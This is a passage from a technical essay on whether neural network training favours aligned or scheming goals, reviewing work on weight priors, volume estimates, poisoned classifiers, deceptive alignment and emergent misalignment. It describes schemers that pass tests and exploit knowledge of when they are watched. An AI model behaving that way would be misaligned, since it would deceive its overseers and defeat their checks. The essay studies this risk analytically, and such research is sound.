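The theory focuses on very small errors because it mainly describes what happens as the amount of data grows. With *n* training examples, the relevant ε is about 1/*n*, which is why a term λ log *n* appears in its formulas. The tolerance for imperfect goals instead depends on how much error people could accept, and collecting more data doesn't reduce it. The region with the smallest λ therefore need not contain most of the acceptable settings.

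These formulas also don't separate aligned models from schemers, because they use the average error on the training distribution. An aligned model and a schemer that perform perfectly in training both have zero error, so V(ε) counts them together. One could compare the local coefficients around each of them, but a small neighborhood doesn't give the total mass of aligned or scheming models.

### From weights to programs

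*From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) defines a quantity C that does separate such models. For a reference network, C is minus log₂ of the share of the prior volume that matches its outputs on *every* possible input. Two networks match on an input if the log-probabilities they assign to each answer differ by at most ε. A schemer that would differ from an aligned model by more than ε on even one possible input doesn't count as a match.

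Bushnaq uses C to bound the error of an ideal learner that starts from the parameter prior and updates by Bayes' rule. Over N predictions, the learner's total error exceeds the reference network's by at most C + Nε bits. With C = 200, N = 10,000 and ε = 0.001, the excess is at most 210 bits, however much the inputs change along the way.

For a set of goals, C is still the number of bits needed to specify a single member with a margin around it. If all the close copies of an acceptable network are acceptable too, its C is an upper limit on the bits needed to specify the acceptable set. The real figure may be far lower, because two models can give quite different answers and both be acceptable.

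Bushnaq also asks whether one could replace a network's prior with a prior over programs with limited time and memory, adding only a constant number of bits. He expects something like this to hold in one direction, because a computer can simulate a network, so a function that takes few bits under the network's prior would also take few bits under the prior over programs. Troiani and Murfet have since proved a related result for programs without those limits. They construct a program that draws weights from the network's prior, a little more precisely at each step, and uses them to generate data. Its probabilities stay within a factor of about 5.2 of the exact ones, or 2.4 bits, however much data there is. An upper bound on the number of bits needed to encode the data under the universal prior therefore includes the term λ log *n* and a constant for describing the network.

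The other direction is harder, and Bushnaq thinks it is probably false for networks in general, since his definition is broad enough to include a family of polynomials. An earlier sketch, *Proof idea*, described learning with recurrent networks, which can run in a loop, as equivalent to induction over programs with limited length, time and memory. But when Bushnaq tried to prove the conjecture for transformers that write out their reasoning, he had trouble keeping unused weights from interfering with the simulated program. His attempts kept multiplying the program's length by a factor greater than 1. With a factor of 1.5, a 100-bit program would take 150 bits and a 1,000-bit program 1,500, so the gap would grow with the program's length.

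### Two simple functions under different priors

Different priors over the same weights can assign quite different numbers of bits, even to very simple functions. Mingard and Skalse (2019) studied a single artificial neuron with *n* inputs, each 0 or 1, in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*. The neuron adds up the weights of the inputs that are 1 and outputs 1 if the total is above zero. They proved that with randomly initialized weights, the number of input patterns for which it outputs 1 is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1.

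With 20 inputs, the set of functions that output 1 for exactly *t* patterns therefore takes 20 bits for every possible *t*. For *t* = 0, the set contains only the function that never outputs 1, so that function takes 20 bits by itself. For *t* near the middle of the range, many functions share the same total probability, so each is less probable on average.

The function "output 1 if any input is 1" is at the other end of the range. The neuron computes it when all 20 weights are positive, and never outputs 1 when no weight is positive. Both functions have very short programs. The table compares how many bits each function takes under three priors, and gives the smallest total size of weights that computes each. These figures follow from the two conditions on the weights.

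| | "Never output 1" | "Output 1 if any input is 1" |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian weights | 20 bits | 20 bits |
| Weights of −1, 0 or 1, equally probable | 11.7 bits | 31.7 bits |
| Sparse weights: 90% zero, 5% each for −1 and 1 | 1.5 bits | 86.4 bits |
| Smallest total size of weights, using −1, 0 and 1 | 0 | 20 |

With Gaussian weights, the two functions are equally probable. Allowing weights of exactly zero makes the first function a million times as probable as the second, because a weight of zero is compatible only with the first. Making most weights zero raises the ratio to about 2⁸⁵. The last row isn't a prior and doesn't measure bits, but a training process that penalizes large weights would favor the first function.

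Buzaglo and colleagues find a similar dependence in larger networks. When all weight values and scaling factors are equally probable, their upper bound on the bits needed to specify a function grows in proportion to the network's width. If training instead selects the solution with the fewest nonzero weights, the bound depends on the size of the smaller network that could compute the function, and hardly at all on the network being trained. A bound based on the magnitudes of the weights also avoids the dependence on width, but it can grow exponentially with the number of layers.

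They also treat continuous weights in a two-layer network, where the number of bits depends partly on how far a neuron's weights can turn before it responds differently to some training example. Each relevant incoming weight takes about 5.8 bits if the weights can turn by one degree, and about 2.5 bits if they can turn by ten. With typical random data, though, the angle they could turn was close to the limit of numerical precision, so this calculation did no better than counting stored values.

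### Sampling or optimizing?

How training selects a function determines whether the set's total prior mass or its simplest member matters, and Buzaglo and colleagues discuss a procedure of each kind. Guess and Check samples random networks from the prior until one fits the training data, so the total mass matters. The other procedure picks the single most probable function that fits, so the simplest member matters.

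In the example with binary weights, the acceptable set takes 7.7 bits and its simplest member takes 10. Suppose the only other function that fits the data is unacceptable and takes 9 bits. Sampling then gives an acceptable function 71 percent of the time, while picking the most probable function always gives the unacceptable one.

Training might also do something in between, such as picking each function with probability proportional to its prior probability raised to some power β. Sampling corresponds to β = 1, and larger values of β concentrate the choice on the most probable functions.

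| β | Chance of an acceptable function |
|---|---|
| 1 | 71% |
| 1.5 | 28% |
| 2 | 20% |
| No limit | 0% |

Most of the change happens early. At β = 2, the 4,096 less probable functions contribute almost nothing, and the result is close to that of comparing only the simplest function on each side.

We also have to specify whether training looks for the most probable weight setting or the most probable function, because the two searches can give different results. Under a Gaussian prior, the most probable weight setting has every weight at zero. In the single-neuron example, a search for the smallest weights would therefore choose "never output 1", although sampling from the same prior gives both functions equally often.

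*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) shows how large the difference can be for transformers that run in a loop and store their weights with fixed precision. The smallest weights that compute a function have a total size of about K/log₂ K, measured in steps of that precision. Most of the information is in which weights are nonzero, and specifying the position of each one takes about log₂ K bits. A function with K of a million bits would need very roughly 50,000 nonzero weights.

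Training usually includes weight decay, which pushes weights toward zero. Musat proves that if this penalty has the right strength and training finds the best possible solution, that solution compresses the data almost as well as the best single function under a universal prior. But this guarantee is about ratios for very complex functions, so it can hold even when the compressed lengths differ by 20 bits, or even thousands.

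The equivalence doesn't seem to extend to probability mass. Musat considers larger and larger networks whose weights are independent draws from the same distribution. If the expected number of nonzero weights grows without limit, networks with small weights become vanishingly rare. If it stays finite, almost no network ever outputs anything. He leaves open whether the first case could still produce a sensible prior over programs.

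A training process that found Musat's optimum would therefore select something close to the simplest program that fits. By the Epstein–Levin theorem, the description length of the simplest member of an ordinary set is about equal to the number of bits a universal prior assigns to the whole set. Neither result applies to a process that samples weights, so one has to estimate the probability mass of the acceptable weight settings directly.

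Two methods of choosing a network can be equally accurate on new examples and still favor different goals, so accuracy doesn't show which process is at work. *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (Harel, Hoza et al., 2024) compares the smallest network that fits a set of noisy data with a random network that fits it. If 10 percent of the labels are wrong at random, then in theory, given enough examples, both networks have an error rate of about 18 percent on new data with the same noise.

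## What has been measured in real networks?

The most direct way to estimate a function's probability under a parameter prior is to draw random weights repeatedly and count how often the network computes that function. This only works for small networks and simple tasks, because a function that takes 50 bits to specify turns up about once in 10¹⁵ draws. For larger networks, researchers have used sampling methods from physics or measured the region around a single trained network. They have also trained the same network many times and counted the resulting functions, but these counts reflect the effects of training as well as the prior.

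### Counting random networks

The main experiment in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* used a network with seven binary inputs, two layers of 40 neurons, and one output. The inputs can form 128 patterns, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis sampled up to ten billion random settings of the weights. The most common functions all had short descriptions by a standard compression measure, and changing the distribution of the weights made little difference.

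The *r*th most probable function had a probability of about 1/(88.7*r*), where 88.7 is the natural logarithm of 2¹²⁸. If this formula holds for all the functions, their probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude. But ten billion draws reach only about the hundred-millionth function, so the formula is an extrapolation beyond that point.

The formula implies that a set can be much more probable than any of its members. The probabilities from any rank to twice that rank add up to about 1/128, or seven bits.

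| Functions | Cost of the most probable one | Cost of the whole set |
|---|---|---|
| The most probable function | 6.5 bits | 6.5 bits |
| Ranks 2²⁰ to 2²¹ | 26.5 bits | 7 bits |
| Ranks 2¹⁰⁰ to 2¹⁰¹ | 106.5 bits | 7 bits |
| Every rank beyond 2⁶⁴ | 70.5 bits | 1 bit |

About half of all random networks would therefore compute a function that takes more than 70 bits to describe on its own. These sets are extreme because they exclude every probable function. If one function in a thousand were acceptable, and the acceptable ones were scattered at random through the list, the acceptable set would take about 10 bits to describe and its most probable member about 16.

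In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when the bias toward simple functions gets weaker. Their networks had the same seven inputs but ten layers of 40 neurons, and used a type of neuron for which a wider spread of random weights weakens the bias. They drew 100 million random settings of the weights for each spread.

With the narrowest spread, random networks were about equally likely to compute a function of any given complexity, because each extra bit of complexity roughly halved a function's probability but doubled the number of functions. With the widest spread, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, an advantage of 83 bits. But there were so many more complex functions that random networks computed them far more often than simple ones.

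The researchers also trained networks on half of the 128 input patterns and tested them on the other half. When the correct function was simple, the networks with the weaker bias toward simplicity made significantly more mistakes. Someone who looked only at individual functions would have seen a strong preference for simplicity in both kinds of network and missed that complex functions dominated one of them.

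### Does training follow the prior?

Most networks learn by stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error on a few examples. It doesn't draw weights at random until a set works, so the prior need not determine what it finds.

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, separate the two influences. For any two sets of weight settings A and B,

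log₂ (chance that training ends in A / chance that it ends in B) = log₂ (mass of A / mass of B) + log₂ (density in A / density in B).

The density of a set is how often training ends in it, relative to the set's prior mass. If schemers had 2¹⁰ times the prior mass of aligned models, but aligned models had 2¹² times the density of schemers, training would be four times as likely to produce an aligned model as a schemer. Random sampling measures prior mass, and repeated training measures how often training ends in each set, so comparing the two gives the density.

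Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, made this comparison for a network with two layers of 1,024 neurons. They trained it a million times from different random weights to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, using 10,000 images. Each run stopped when the network made no mistakes on those images. The researchers then recorded its answers on 100 other images and counted each pattern of answers as one function, so there were 2¹⁰⁰ possible functions.

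Random weights would almost never fit 10,000 images, so the researchers compared the training runs with samples from a Gaussian process, which approximates a very wide random network. They conditioned it on the training images and drew a million samples. The two methods had 913 functions in common, which accounted for 97.7 percent of the training runs and 99.96 percent of the random samples. Their probabilities under the two methods usually agreed to within a factor of ten. The researchers also found strong correlations between the methods when they used other variants of gradient descent, images of clothing, or film reviews.

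These figures also show that an acceptable set can take very few bits to specify once the data have ruled out most alternatives. Suppose a function is acceptable if it makes at most three mistakes on the 100 images. Only 166,751 of the 2¹⁰⁰ functions qualify, so the set would take about 83 bits if all functions were equally probable. But the random samples averaged 1.61 mistakes, so at least about 60 percent of them made three or fewer, which means the acceptable set takes less than one bit.

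A factor of ten is small when probabilities range over dozens of orders of magnitude, but it is still 3.3 bits, which could matter in a close comparison between aligned models and schemers. The experiment also provides little evidence about functions that neither method found in a million tries.

### Training by random sampling alone

In 2022, Chiang and colleagues extended the idea with what they called the volume hypothesis. It holds that networks that generalize well occupy much more of the weight space than networks that fit the training data but generalize badly, and that any bias from gradient descent itself is secondary. As evidence, they reported that networks found by random sampling alone (Guess and Check) generalized much like networks trained by gradient descent.

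In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) found a problem with that comparison. They used each method to produce 2,000 networks that tell handwritten zeros from sevens, using 16 training images. With Chiang and colleagues' starting weights, gradient descent got 83.6 percent of new images right and Guess and Check got 82.8 percent. But those starting weights were so large that gradient descent practically stopped as soon as a network fit the data. With standard starting weights, gradient descent's accuracy rose to 96.3 percent, while Guess and Check's stayed about the same.

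They also started gradient descent from networks that Guess and Check had found. These already fit the training images perfectly, yet further training improved almost all of them on new images. In this setting, gradient descent found unusually good networks that random sampling seldom reached. Widening the networks increased gradient descent's advantage. Deepening them helped neither method and always made the randomly sampled networks worse.

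These tests used at most 32 images because Guess and Check quickly becomes impractical. A network that picks between two answers at random has one chance in 2ⁿ of fitting *n* images, so each additional image doubles the expected number of tries. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, used more data by adapting methods from molecular simulation to estimate how much of the weight space has each combination of training and test performance. Among networks with low training error, the most common kind generally did at least as well on new data as networks trained by gradient descent. The version published in 2026 adds that this effect was stronger in narrower networks.

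Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) suspected in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* that the amount of data explained the disagreement. They trained networks with about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either −1 or 1, on 30, 300 or 600 images from ten categories.

They used the Wang–Landau algorithm to estimate how common different networks are. It moves through the weight space by flipping a few weights at a time and keeps a running estimate of how many settings have each combination of training and test accuracy. It is more likely to accept a move toward a combination that seems rare than toward one that seems common. Once it has visited all the combinations about equally often, the estimates show how much more common one is than another, even when random draws would never have found either.

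The table gives the results for their smallest network on handwritten digits. The random column shows the most common test accuracy among networks that fit all the training images.

| Training images | Random network | Gradient descent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 55.9% | 27.4 points |
| 300 | 66.6% | 78.3% | 11.7 points |
| 600 | 75.0% | 81.7% | 6.7 points |

The gap shrank in most of their other comparisons too, but it didn't disappear. With 600 images, the widest network still did 10 to 12 points better with gradient descent. When each adjustment used all 600 images instead of a small batch, the smallest network reached 88.5 percent, which doubled the gap in the last row to 13.5 points.

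Theory gives some support to the idea that random networks can generalize given enough data. In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) prove this for networks with continuous weights, provided that a smaller network could explain the data.

How long training lasts can also affect which networks it finds. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* studies networks that suddenly begin to generalize long after they have fit their training data. It compares gradient descent to cooling a liquid so quickly that it becomes a glass, and finds that fast "cooling" can trap a network in a solution that doesn't generalize. While a network is trapped, the prior mass in better solutions is a poor guide to what training has produced.

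### Measuring the space around one network

For a larger network, one can ask how far its weights can move before its behavior changes. Scherlis and Belrose call the prior probability of the surrounding region its local volume. They estimate it as follows:

1. Start from the trained network and choose a random direction in weight space.
2. Search for the distance at which the network's outputs differ from the original by more than a fixed limit. They usually set this limit at an average KL divergence of about 0.014 bits.
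3. Repeat this for many directions, usually 100 or more.
4. Raise each distance to the power of the number of weights, take the average, and convert it to a volume. If the prior is Gaussian, the calculation also takes into account that some weights are more probable than others.

Minus log₂ of the result is an estimate of how many bits it takes to specify the region.

The fourth step causes a serious problem in networks with millions of weights, because the directions with the longest distances dominate the average and a random sample almost never includes them.

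Suppose a region has 1,000 dimensions and is shaped like a stretched ball, extending a distance of 1 from its center in half of the dimensions and 100 in the other half. A ball of the same volume would have a radius of 10. But a line drawn from the center in a random direction runs partly along the short dimensions, so it usually leaves the region at a distance of about 1.4. Using 1.4 as the radius instead of 10 makes the volume too small by a factor of about 7¹⁰⁰⁰ and overstates the description length by roughly 2,800 bits.

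The method is much less likely to overestimate the volume than to underestimate it. The chance of overestimating it by a factor of 1,000 is at most one in 1,000. The method therefore gives a reliable upper limit on the region's description length, though the limit may be far too high. Scherlis and Belrose improve the method by choosing more directions along which the weights seem to matter little, using statistics that a common training method already collects, and then correcting for that choice. They say it is still unclear how close the improved estimates are to the true volume.

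They applied the method to networks of three sizes:

- a digit classifier with 4,810 weights
- an image classifier with 3.4 million weights
- Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights

For Pythia, the estimated chance of drawing a network from the same region was one in 10³⁶⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰, or about 1.2 billion bits. That is 39 bits per weight, more than the 32 bits commonly used to store one. Either the estimated bit count is far too high or training moved many weights to values that are very improbable under the prior. Halving the permitted difference in outputs added about half a bit per weight, or 15 million bits in total. A 10- or 20-bit difference between an aligned model and a schemer would be undetectable at this scale unless nearly all of the error were the same for both.

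The method can still detect large differences. Scherlis and Belrose compared two versions of the 3.4-million-weight classifier, one of which they had "poisoned" by rewarding it for doing badly on held-out images. In an earlier experiment described in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, poisoned networks fit their training data almost perfectly but got less than 53 percent of new cases right, where guessing would get 50 percent. The ordinary network got 98.5 percent.

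The poisoned classifier ended up with a smaller local volume than the ordinary one, as the volume hypothesis predicts. But its volume was larger for much of training and fell below the ordinary classifier's only after about 30,000 steps, when the two began to perform very differently on held-out images. The final difference in volume was visible even on ordinary training images, where the two networks behaved alike.

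Compression is another way to estimate the information in a trained network. If a shorter encoding of the weights barely changes performance, the network needed fewer bits than its size suggests. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, 2025) connects this idea to singular learning theory. It proves that data can be encoded in two parts, a network and then the data given that network, with an overhead that depends on the local learning coefficient. It also compares that coefficient with practical ways of compressing networks.

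### Why one region isn't enough

A local volume leaves out most of the weight settings that compute the same function. Reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change the network's outputs. A layer of 1,024 different neurons has about 2⁸⁷⁷⁰ possible orders, each with a different setting of the weights. A local estimate covers only the region around one of these settings, so it can overstate the function's description length by about 8,770 bits for that layer alone.

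This error cancels out if two networks have the same design and their neurons are all different, but the number of *different functions* in a class doesn't. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) notes that individual regions need not be large if there are many of them.

Suppose the region around an ordinary network takes 1,000 bits to specify and the region around a poisoned one takes 1,050. The ordinary region is 2⁵⁰ times as probable, but poisoned networks would be more probable overall if they had more than 2⁵⁰ times as many regions of that size. They might well have that many, since there are about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to guess the answers to 1,000 two-choice questions and only one way to get them all right.

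The comparison of local volumes therefore has the same weakness as comparing the simplest aligned goal with the simplest scheming goal. It can show that a particular bad network is more complex than a particular good one without showing which kind has more mass. Pakman and colleagues' method does compare whole classes, because it counts every setting with a given accuracy, wherever it is. But it took up to 645 hours for networks with about 150,000 weights, and it estimated only the relative sizes of the classes it covered. (For predicting which of two classes training will favor, relative sizes would be enough.)

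### From image labels to goals

None of these experiments measured the prior mass of aligned or scheming goals. Most of the networks classified images or computed small Boolean functions, and the researchers grouped them by their answers, which is easy when someone already knows the right answers. Comparing goals would require networks capable enough to have goals and a reliable way to tell which goal each network has.

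Such a test would also have to be fast. In the longest run of Pakman and colleagues' algorithm, each of several parallel searches evaluated nearly a billion networks. It is possible to check a small network's accuracy that many times, but nobody could investigate a billion capable models by hand. Ordinary performance tests wouldn't be enough, because a schemer would try to pass them.

Repeated training needs fewer evaluations, but it can only detect common outcomes. If a developer trained 1,000 models from different random weights and a perfect test found no schemers, the chance of getting one would be below 0.3 percent, with 95 percent confidence. Specifying a schemer would then take at least 8.4 bits after training. With a million runs and no schemers, that minimum would rise to about 18 bits. A million runs are feasible for a small digit classifier but far too expensive for a large language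 model.

Poisoned networks are the closest thing to schemers in these experiments, since they do well on the training data and badly elsewhere. But a poisoned network has to get a particular set of images wrong, and storing those mistakes may take a lot of information. A schemer could generalize very well and might need only a little extra information to use everything it had learned, including knowledge of when people are watching, for a different goal. So the poisoned network's smaller volume is some evidence that training resists memorized mistakes, but much weaker evidence about how many bits a scheming goal would take.

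Scherlis and Belrose hope that local volume can eventually help detect scheming and other hidden behavior. In principle, a model with an additional hidden behavior might occupy a smaller region than one without it, even if both act the same in ordinary use. A smaller volume could therefore be a useful warning about a particular model. Estimating how likely training is to produce schemers would still require identifying the other models with scheming goals and adding up their probabilities.

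## How many bits are needed once the model already understands the world?

The volume estimates for trained networks start from random weights, so they include the bits for everything the network has learned, such as grammar and facts. Developers usually train a model's goals after it has learned to predict large amounts of text, and by then it has concepts like honesty, reward and obedience. The relevant prior is therefore conditional on that knowledge, and the relevant description length is the number of additional bits needed to make the model pursue an acceptable goal.

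Selecting a goal from the concepts a model already has can take far fewer bits than defining it from scratch. Suppose it takes 10,000 bits to define honesty. If a model already has the concept, along with 999 others that it could pursue just as easily, selecting honesty takes only ten bits. The model still contains the 10,000-bit definition, but a schemer contains it too. As Carlsmith points out, a model that games its training has to understand what its developers want, so leaving honesty out of its goal doesn't remove the concept from the network.

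He also estimates the size of such a concept. If a model with a trillion parameters (weights) devotes 1 percent of them to 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each concept takes about a million parameters, or a millionth of the network. He thinks the true figure is lower.

### Choosing among concepts

Hubinger describes a goal as a pointer, meaning a part of the network that amounts to "pursue that", where "that" is a concept stored elsewhere in it. Carlsmith doubts that we should rely on this picture very much, but he uses it to ask why some goals would be simpler than others. Wabi-sabi, the Japanese appreciation of imperfect and impermanent beauty, may be harder to represent than pleasure, but it isn't obviously harder to point to.

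One possible reason is that the model has something like a numbered database of concepts, with the simplest first. In Carlsmith's example, pleasure is number 15 and wabi-sabi is number 125,355. Those numbers take 4 and 17 bits to write in binary, so pointing to wabi-sabi takes 13 more bits than pointing to pleasure, even if the concepts themselves differ by thousands of parameters.

For an upper limit, Carlsmith supposes that a model has 2⁵⁰ concepts (about a quadrillion) that could become goals. Each concept can have its own 50-bit label, so an efficient set of labels needs at most 50 bits on average. If the simplest goal that does well in training without scheming has a pointer of average length, and each bit takes one parameter, that pointer needs at most 50 more parameters than the simplest schemer's. Fifty parameters are one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model, and Carlsmith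 thinks the schemer's advantage is probably very small.

Whether 50 bits is small depends on why training favors simplicity. The reason Carlsmith finds most convincing is that a simpler goal frees parameters for other uses, and 50 extra parameters would hardly help a model with a trillion. But if each additional bit halves a goal's prior probability, 50 additional bits lower that probability by a factor of about 10¹⁵.

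The estimate is also for one concept at a time. Suppose 2³⁰ of the 2⁵⁰ concepts would be acceptable goals, and all of them are equally easy to select. Each concept takes 50 bits, but the acceptable set has a prior mass of 2³⁰/2⁵⁰ = 2⁻²⁰, so it takes only 20. (This extension to sets is an inference from Carlsmith's example, and nobody knows the real number of acceptable concepts.)

The number of bits needed changes if some concepts are easier to select than others. Suppose 2²⁰ easy concepts share nearly all the prior probability, so each takes about 20 bits to select, and the rest share the remaining 1/1,024, so each takes about 60 bits. Every row of the table still has 2³⁰ acceptable concepts.

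| Acceptable concepts among the easy ones | Cost of the simplest acceptable concept | Cost of the acceptable set |
|---|---|---|
| none | 60 bits | 30 bits |
| 1 | 20 bits | 20 bits |
| 2¹⁰ | 20 bits | 10 bits |
| 2¹⁹ | 20 bits | 1 bit |

If acceptable concepts are as common among the easy concepts as they are overall, about one acceptable concept will be easy, and the set takes 20 bits as before. In the last row, half of the easy concepts are acceptable, and the other billion or so acceptable concepts make almost no difference.

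Carlsmith mentions that a concept might be easy to select if it was important during training. He compares this to people, for whom "threat" seems a simpler idea than "hydrogen", perhaps because threats mattered more to our ancestors. This would make the goals developers intend easier to select, since training is full of examples of them. It would also make it easier to select reward as a goal, or any scheming goal that happened to come up often.

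### Pointing at the right thing

Having the right concept somewhere in the network doesn't guarantee that a pointer to it is simple. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger gives the example of a duckling that has to care about its mother. It isn't born with a detailed idea of her, so it follows a simple rule: care about the first thing it sees. This usually works, but if a person raised the duckling, it will care about the person. Even if it later learns which duck is its mother, it will still care about the person, because its rule refers to the first thing it saw.

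A model could make the same sort of mistake about its developers' wishes. Its pointer might refer to the contents of a certain computer file, or to whatever the person in a certain chair or the head of the company says. Hubinger expects training to correct such mistakes one at a time, as it reaches cases where they hurt performance. He calls this a long and difficult path. In his account, a schemer doesn't need the pointer because it will use anything it knows about what its developers want.

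The 20 bits in the earlier example may specify the concept but not how the model connects it to the world. If there were 1,024 equally probable ways to make that connection and four were good enough, narrowing the options to those four would take another eight bits. If only one were good enough, it would take ten. These extra bits can be hard to get from training because, as with the duckling's rule, a wrong connection may work in almost every case the model has seen.

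Hubinger's argument is mainly about how many steps training has to take, which is different from how long the goal's description is. But the two are related if each correction adds information that wasn't already in the pointer.

### How short can a change to a pretrained model be?

Researchers haven't measured how many bits it takes to give a model an acceptable goal. They have measured how little information it takes to make a pretrained model good at a task. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, define the complexity of a task T, given a model's weights θ, as

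C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T when it has access to θ.

No algorithm can compute the description length, so the estimates come from searching for short programs that work, each of which gives an upper limit. A program might contain a prompt, some training examples or a small set of extra weights. The model itself is used to compress the prompts and examples, and code in standard Python libraries doesn't count toward the length.

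With a program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, the pretrained model Olmo3-32B solved 72.2 percent of a set of grade-school math problems. Without such help, the three pretrained models they tested solved between 2.6 and 29.6 percent. Higher scores could take far more. The smaller Olmo3-7B needed about five million bits to reach its best score on the same problems. After its developers had given it further training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference. (That training included examples from the same collection of problems, which may explain part of the change.)

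This definition uses the length of the shortest program whose score passes a threshold, so it measures the simplest member of the acceptable set. If 2¹⁰⁰⁰ different programs of 4,358 bits all worked, the set as a whole would need only about 3,358 bits. The measured lengths are therefore rough upper limits for both the simplest member and the set, under a prior over programs that can use the model's weights.

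Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, looked for very small changes to the weights using reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever earned reward. They kept the original weights fixed and trained an adapter, a small add-on that adjusts their effect. A few trained numbers control a much larger change because fixed random matrices spread their effect across the network. The table shows average scores on six math tests for a model with 7.6 billion parameters. The sizes assume 16 bits per parameter.

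| Trained parameters | Size | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40.3% |
| 13 | 208 bits | 50.1% |
| 196 | 3,136 bits | 53.2% |
| 100,352 | 1.6 million bits | 54.6% |
| All 7.6 billion | 122 billion bits | 55.2% |

Thirteen parameters were enough for about two thirds of the improvement. In a separate experiment on grade-school problems, training thirteen parameters raised the score from 76 to 91 percent. However, the paper's table of harder tests lists the same model at 88.2 percent on those problems before this training, which would make the gain much smaller. Larger models generally needed fewer trained parameters than smaller ones.

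Supervised training, in which the model imitates worked solutions, did much worse at this size. It reached 83 percent with 13 parameters and only 84 percent with 120. Morris and colleagues suggest that imitation makes a model store irrelevant details of each solution, while a reward only indicates whether an attempt succeeded.

The 208 bits are again the length of one successful adapter. Calculating the description length of the whole set would require knowing what share of the 2²⁰⁸ possible settings works about as well. If all settings were equally probable and one in 1,000 worked, describing the set would take only ten bits. Morris and colleagues didn't measure that share.

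*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports similar results for parameters chosen at random. Training 10 to 100 of them recovered up to half the improvement from training the whole network, but recovering 95 percent took thousands or tens of thousands.

It is also possible to measure the information a model takes from its training examples, however many parameters it has. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, do this as follows:

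1. Before the model trains on an example, count the bits needed to encode the right answer using the model's current prediction.
2. Subtract the average number of bits that the finished model needs for a new example.
3. Add up the differences over all the training examples.

Suppose a model is trained on 1,000 yes-or-no questions. It guesses on the first ten, at one bit each, then learns the task and needs only 0.1 bits for each later question, including questions outside the training set. Counting only the bits above that final rate, the total is 10 × (1 − 0.1) = 9 bits. *Bits That Count* uses this measure to show that bringing out an ability a model already has takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching it a new one. In many cases, a few bits from a single example are enough to reach a large part of the model's best performance.

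These results make it plausible that a pretrained model needs few extra bits to start behaving quite differently, but they are weaker evidence about the exact number. Morris and colleagues suggest that their model already knew the math and perhaps only had to change its style, for example by writing longer answers. They tested only math, and giving a model an acceptable goal might take a similarly small change or a much larger one.

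### Which changes does training prefer?

If training starts from a pretrained model, the prior should favor models that are close to it in some sense. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that reinforcement learning favors solutions whose outputs stay close to the original model's in KL divergence. In one experiment, a small network had to label pictures of digits, and any even digit was a correct label for a picture of an even digit. Reinforcement learning and supervised training could both reach high accuracy, but the supervised network had to imitate one arbitrary choice of correct labels, which moved it further from the original and made it forget more of an earlier task.

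The number of bits needed to specify a set is the smallest KL divergence from the prior of any distribution inside the set, and the same measure applies to a network's answers. Suppose that for a certain picture, the original network answers "4" with probability 40 percent, "2" with probability 10 percent, and an odd digit otherwise. The closest network that always gives an even answer is one bit away and keeps "4" four times as probable as "2". A network that always answers "2" is 3.3 bits away. If reinforcement learning finds the closest solution, the relevant number is the number of bits needed to specify the whole set of correct answers. This inference doesn't extend to goals, because a schemer and an aligned model that give the same answers in training are equally close to the original on that task.

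Closeness in the weights can favor broader behavior than the training examples show. In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. It then gave bad advice on about 60 percent of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40 percent of general ones. This is called emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on harmful examples of one kind starts to behave badly on unrelated subjects.

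To get a model that was bad only at medicine, the researchers had to add a penalty for changing its answers on other subjects. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65 percent of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. The researchers then compared the narrow and general solutions using three kinds of small adapter.

- **Size of the change.** The general solution fit the training data better, and did so with a smaller change to the weights.
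- **Stability under noise.** When they added random noise to the adapters, the narrow solution got worse faster.
- **Stability under further training.** When they removed the penalty and went on training, the narrow solution turned back into the general one.

Under a Gaussian prior centered on the pretrained weights, smaller changes are more probable. A solution that withstands more noise probably has more working weight settings around it. Both measures therefore suggest that the general solution takes fewer bits. But they compare particular solutions and don't count how many narrow ones there are. However, the general solution's outputs had about twice the KL divergence from the original model's, even on medical questions, so a training method that kept outputs as close as possible to the original's might lead to the narrow solution.

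Surprisingly, the general model, which is bad at everything, is better at imitating bad medical advice than the narrow model. In the comments, one of the researchers suggested that a narrow model needs something like a check for whether a question is medical, and that each of the rare failures of this check adds many bits. Suppose the general model always gives the expected answer a probability of 60 percent, so that encoding each answer takes 0.74 bits. The narrow model gives it 70 percent in most cases but 0.1 percent in the one case in 20 where the check fails. Its average probability is higher, at 66.5 percent, but it needs an average of 0.99 bits per answer. Another commenter doubted this explanation, because language models are very good at recognizing medical questions.

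A third commenter pointed out that another model had written the bad advice by following a short instruction to be subtly harmful. Learning that instruction may be easier than learning it together with an exception for every other subject. On this view, an acceptable goal would take few bits to specify if it were a broad trait that the model already represents, and more bits if it needed exceptions that don't follow from what the model has already learned.

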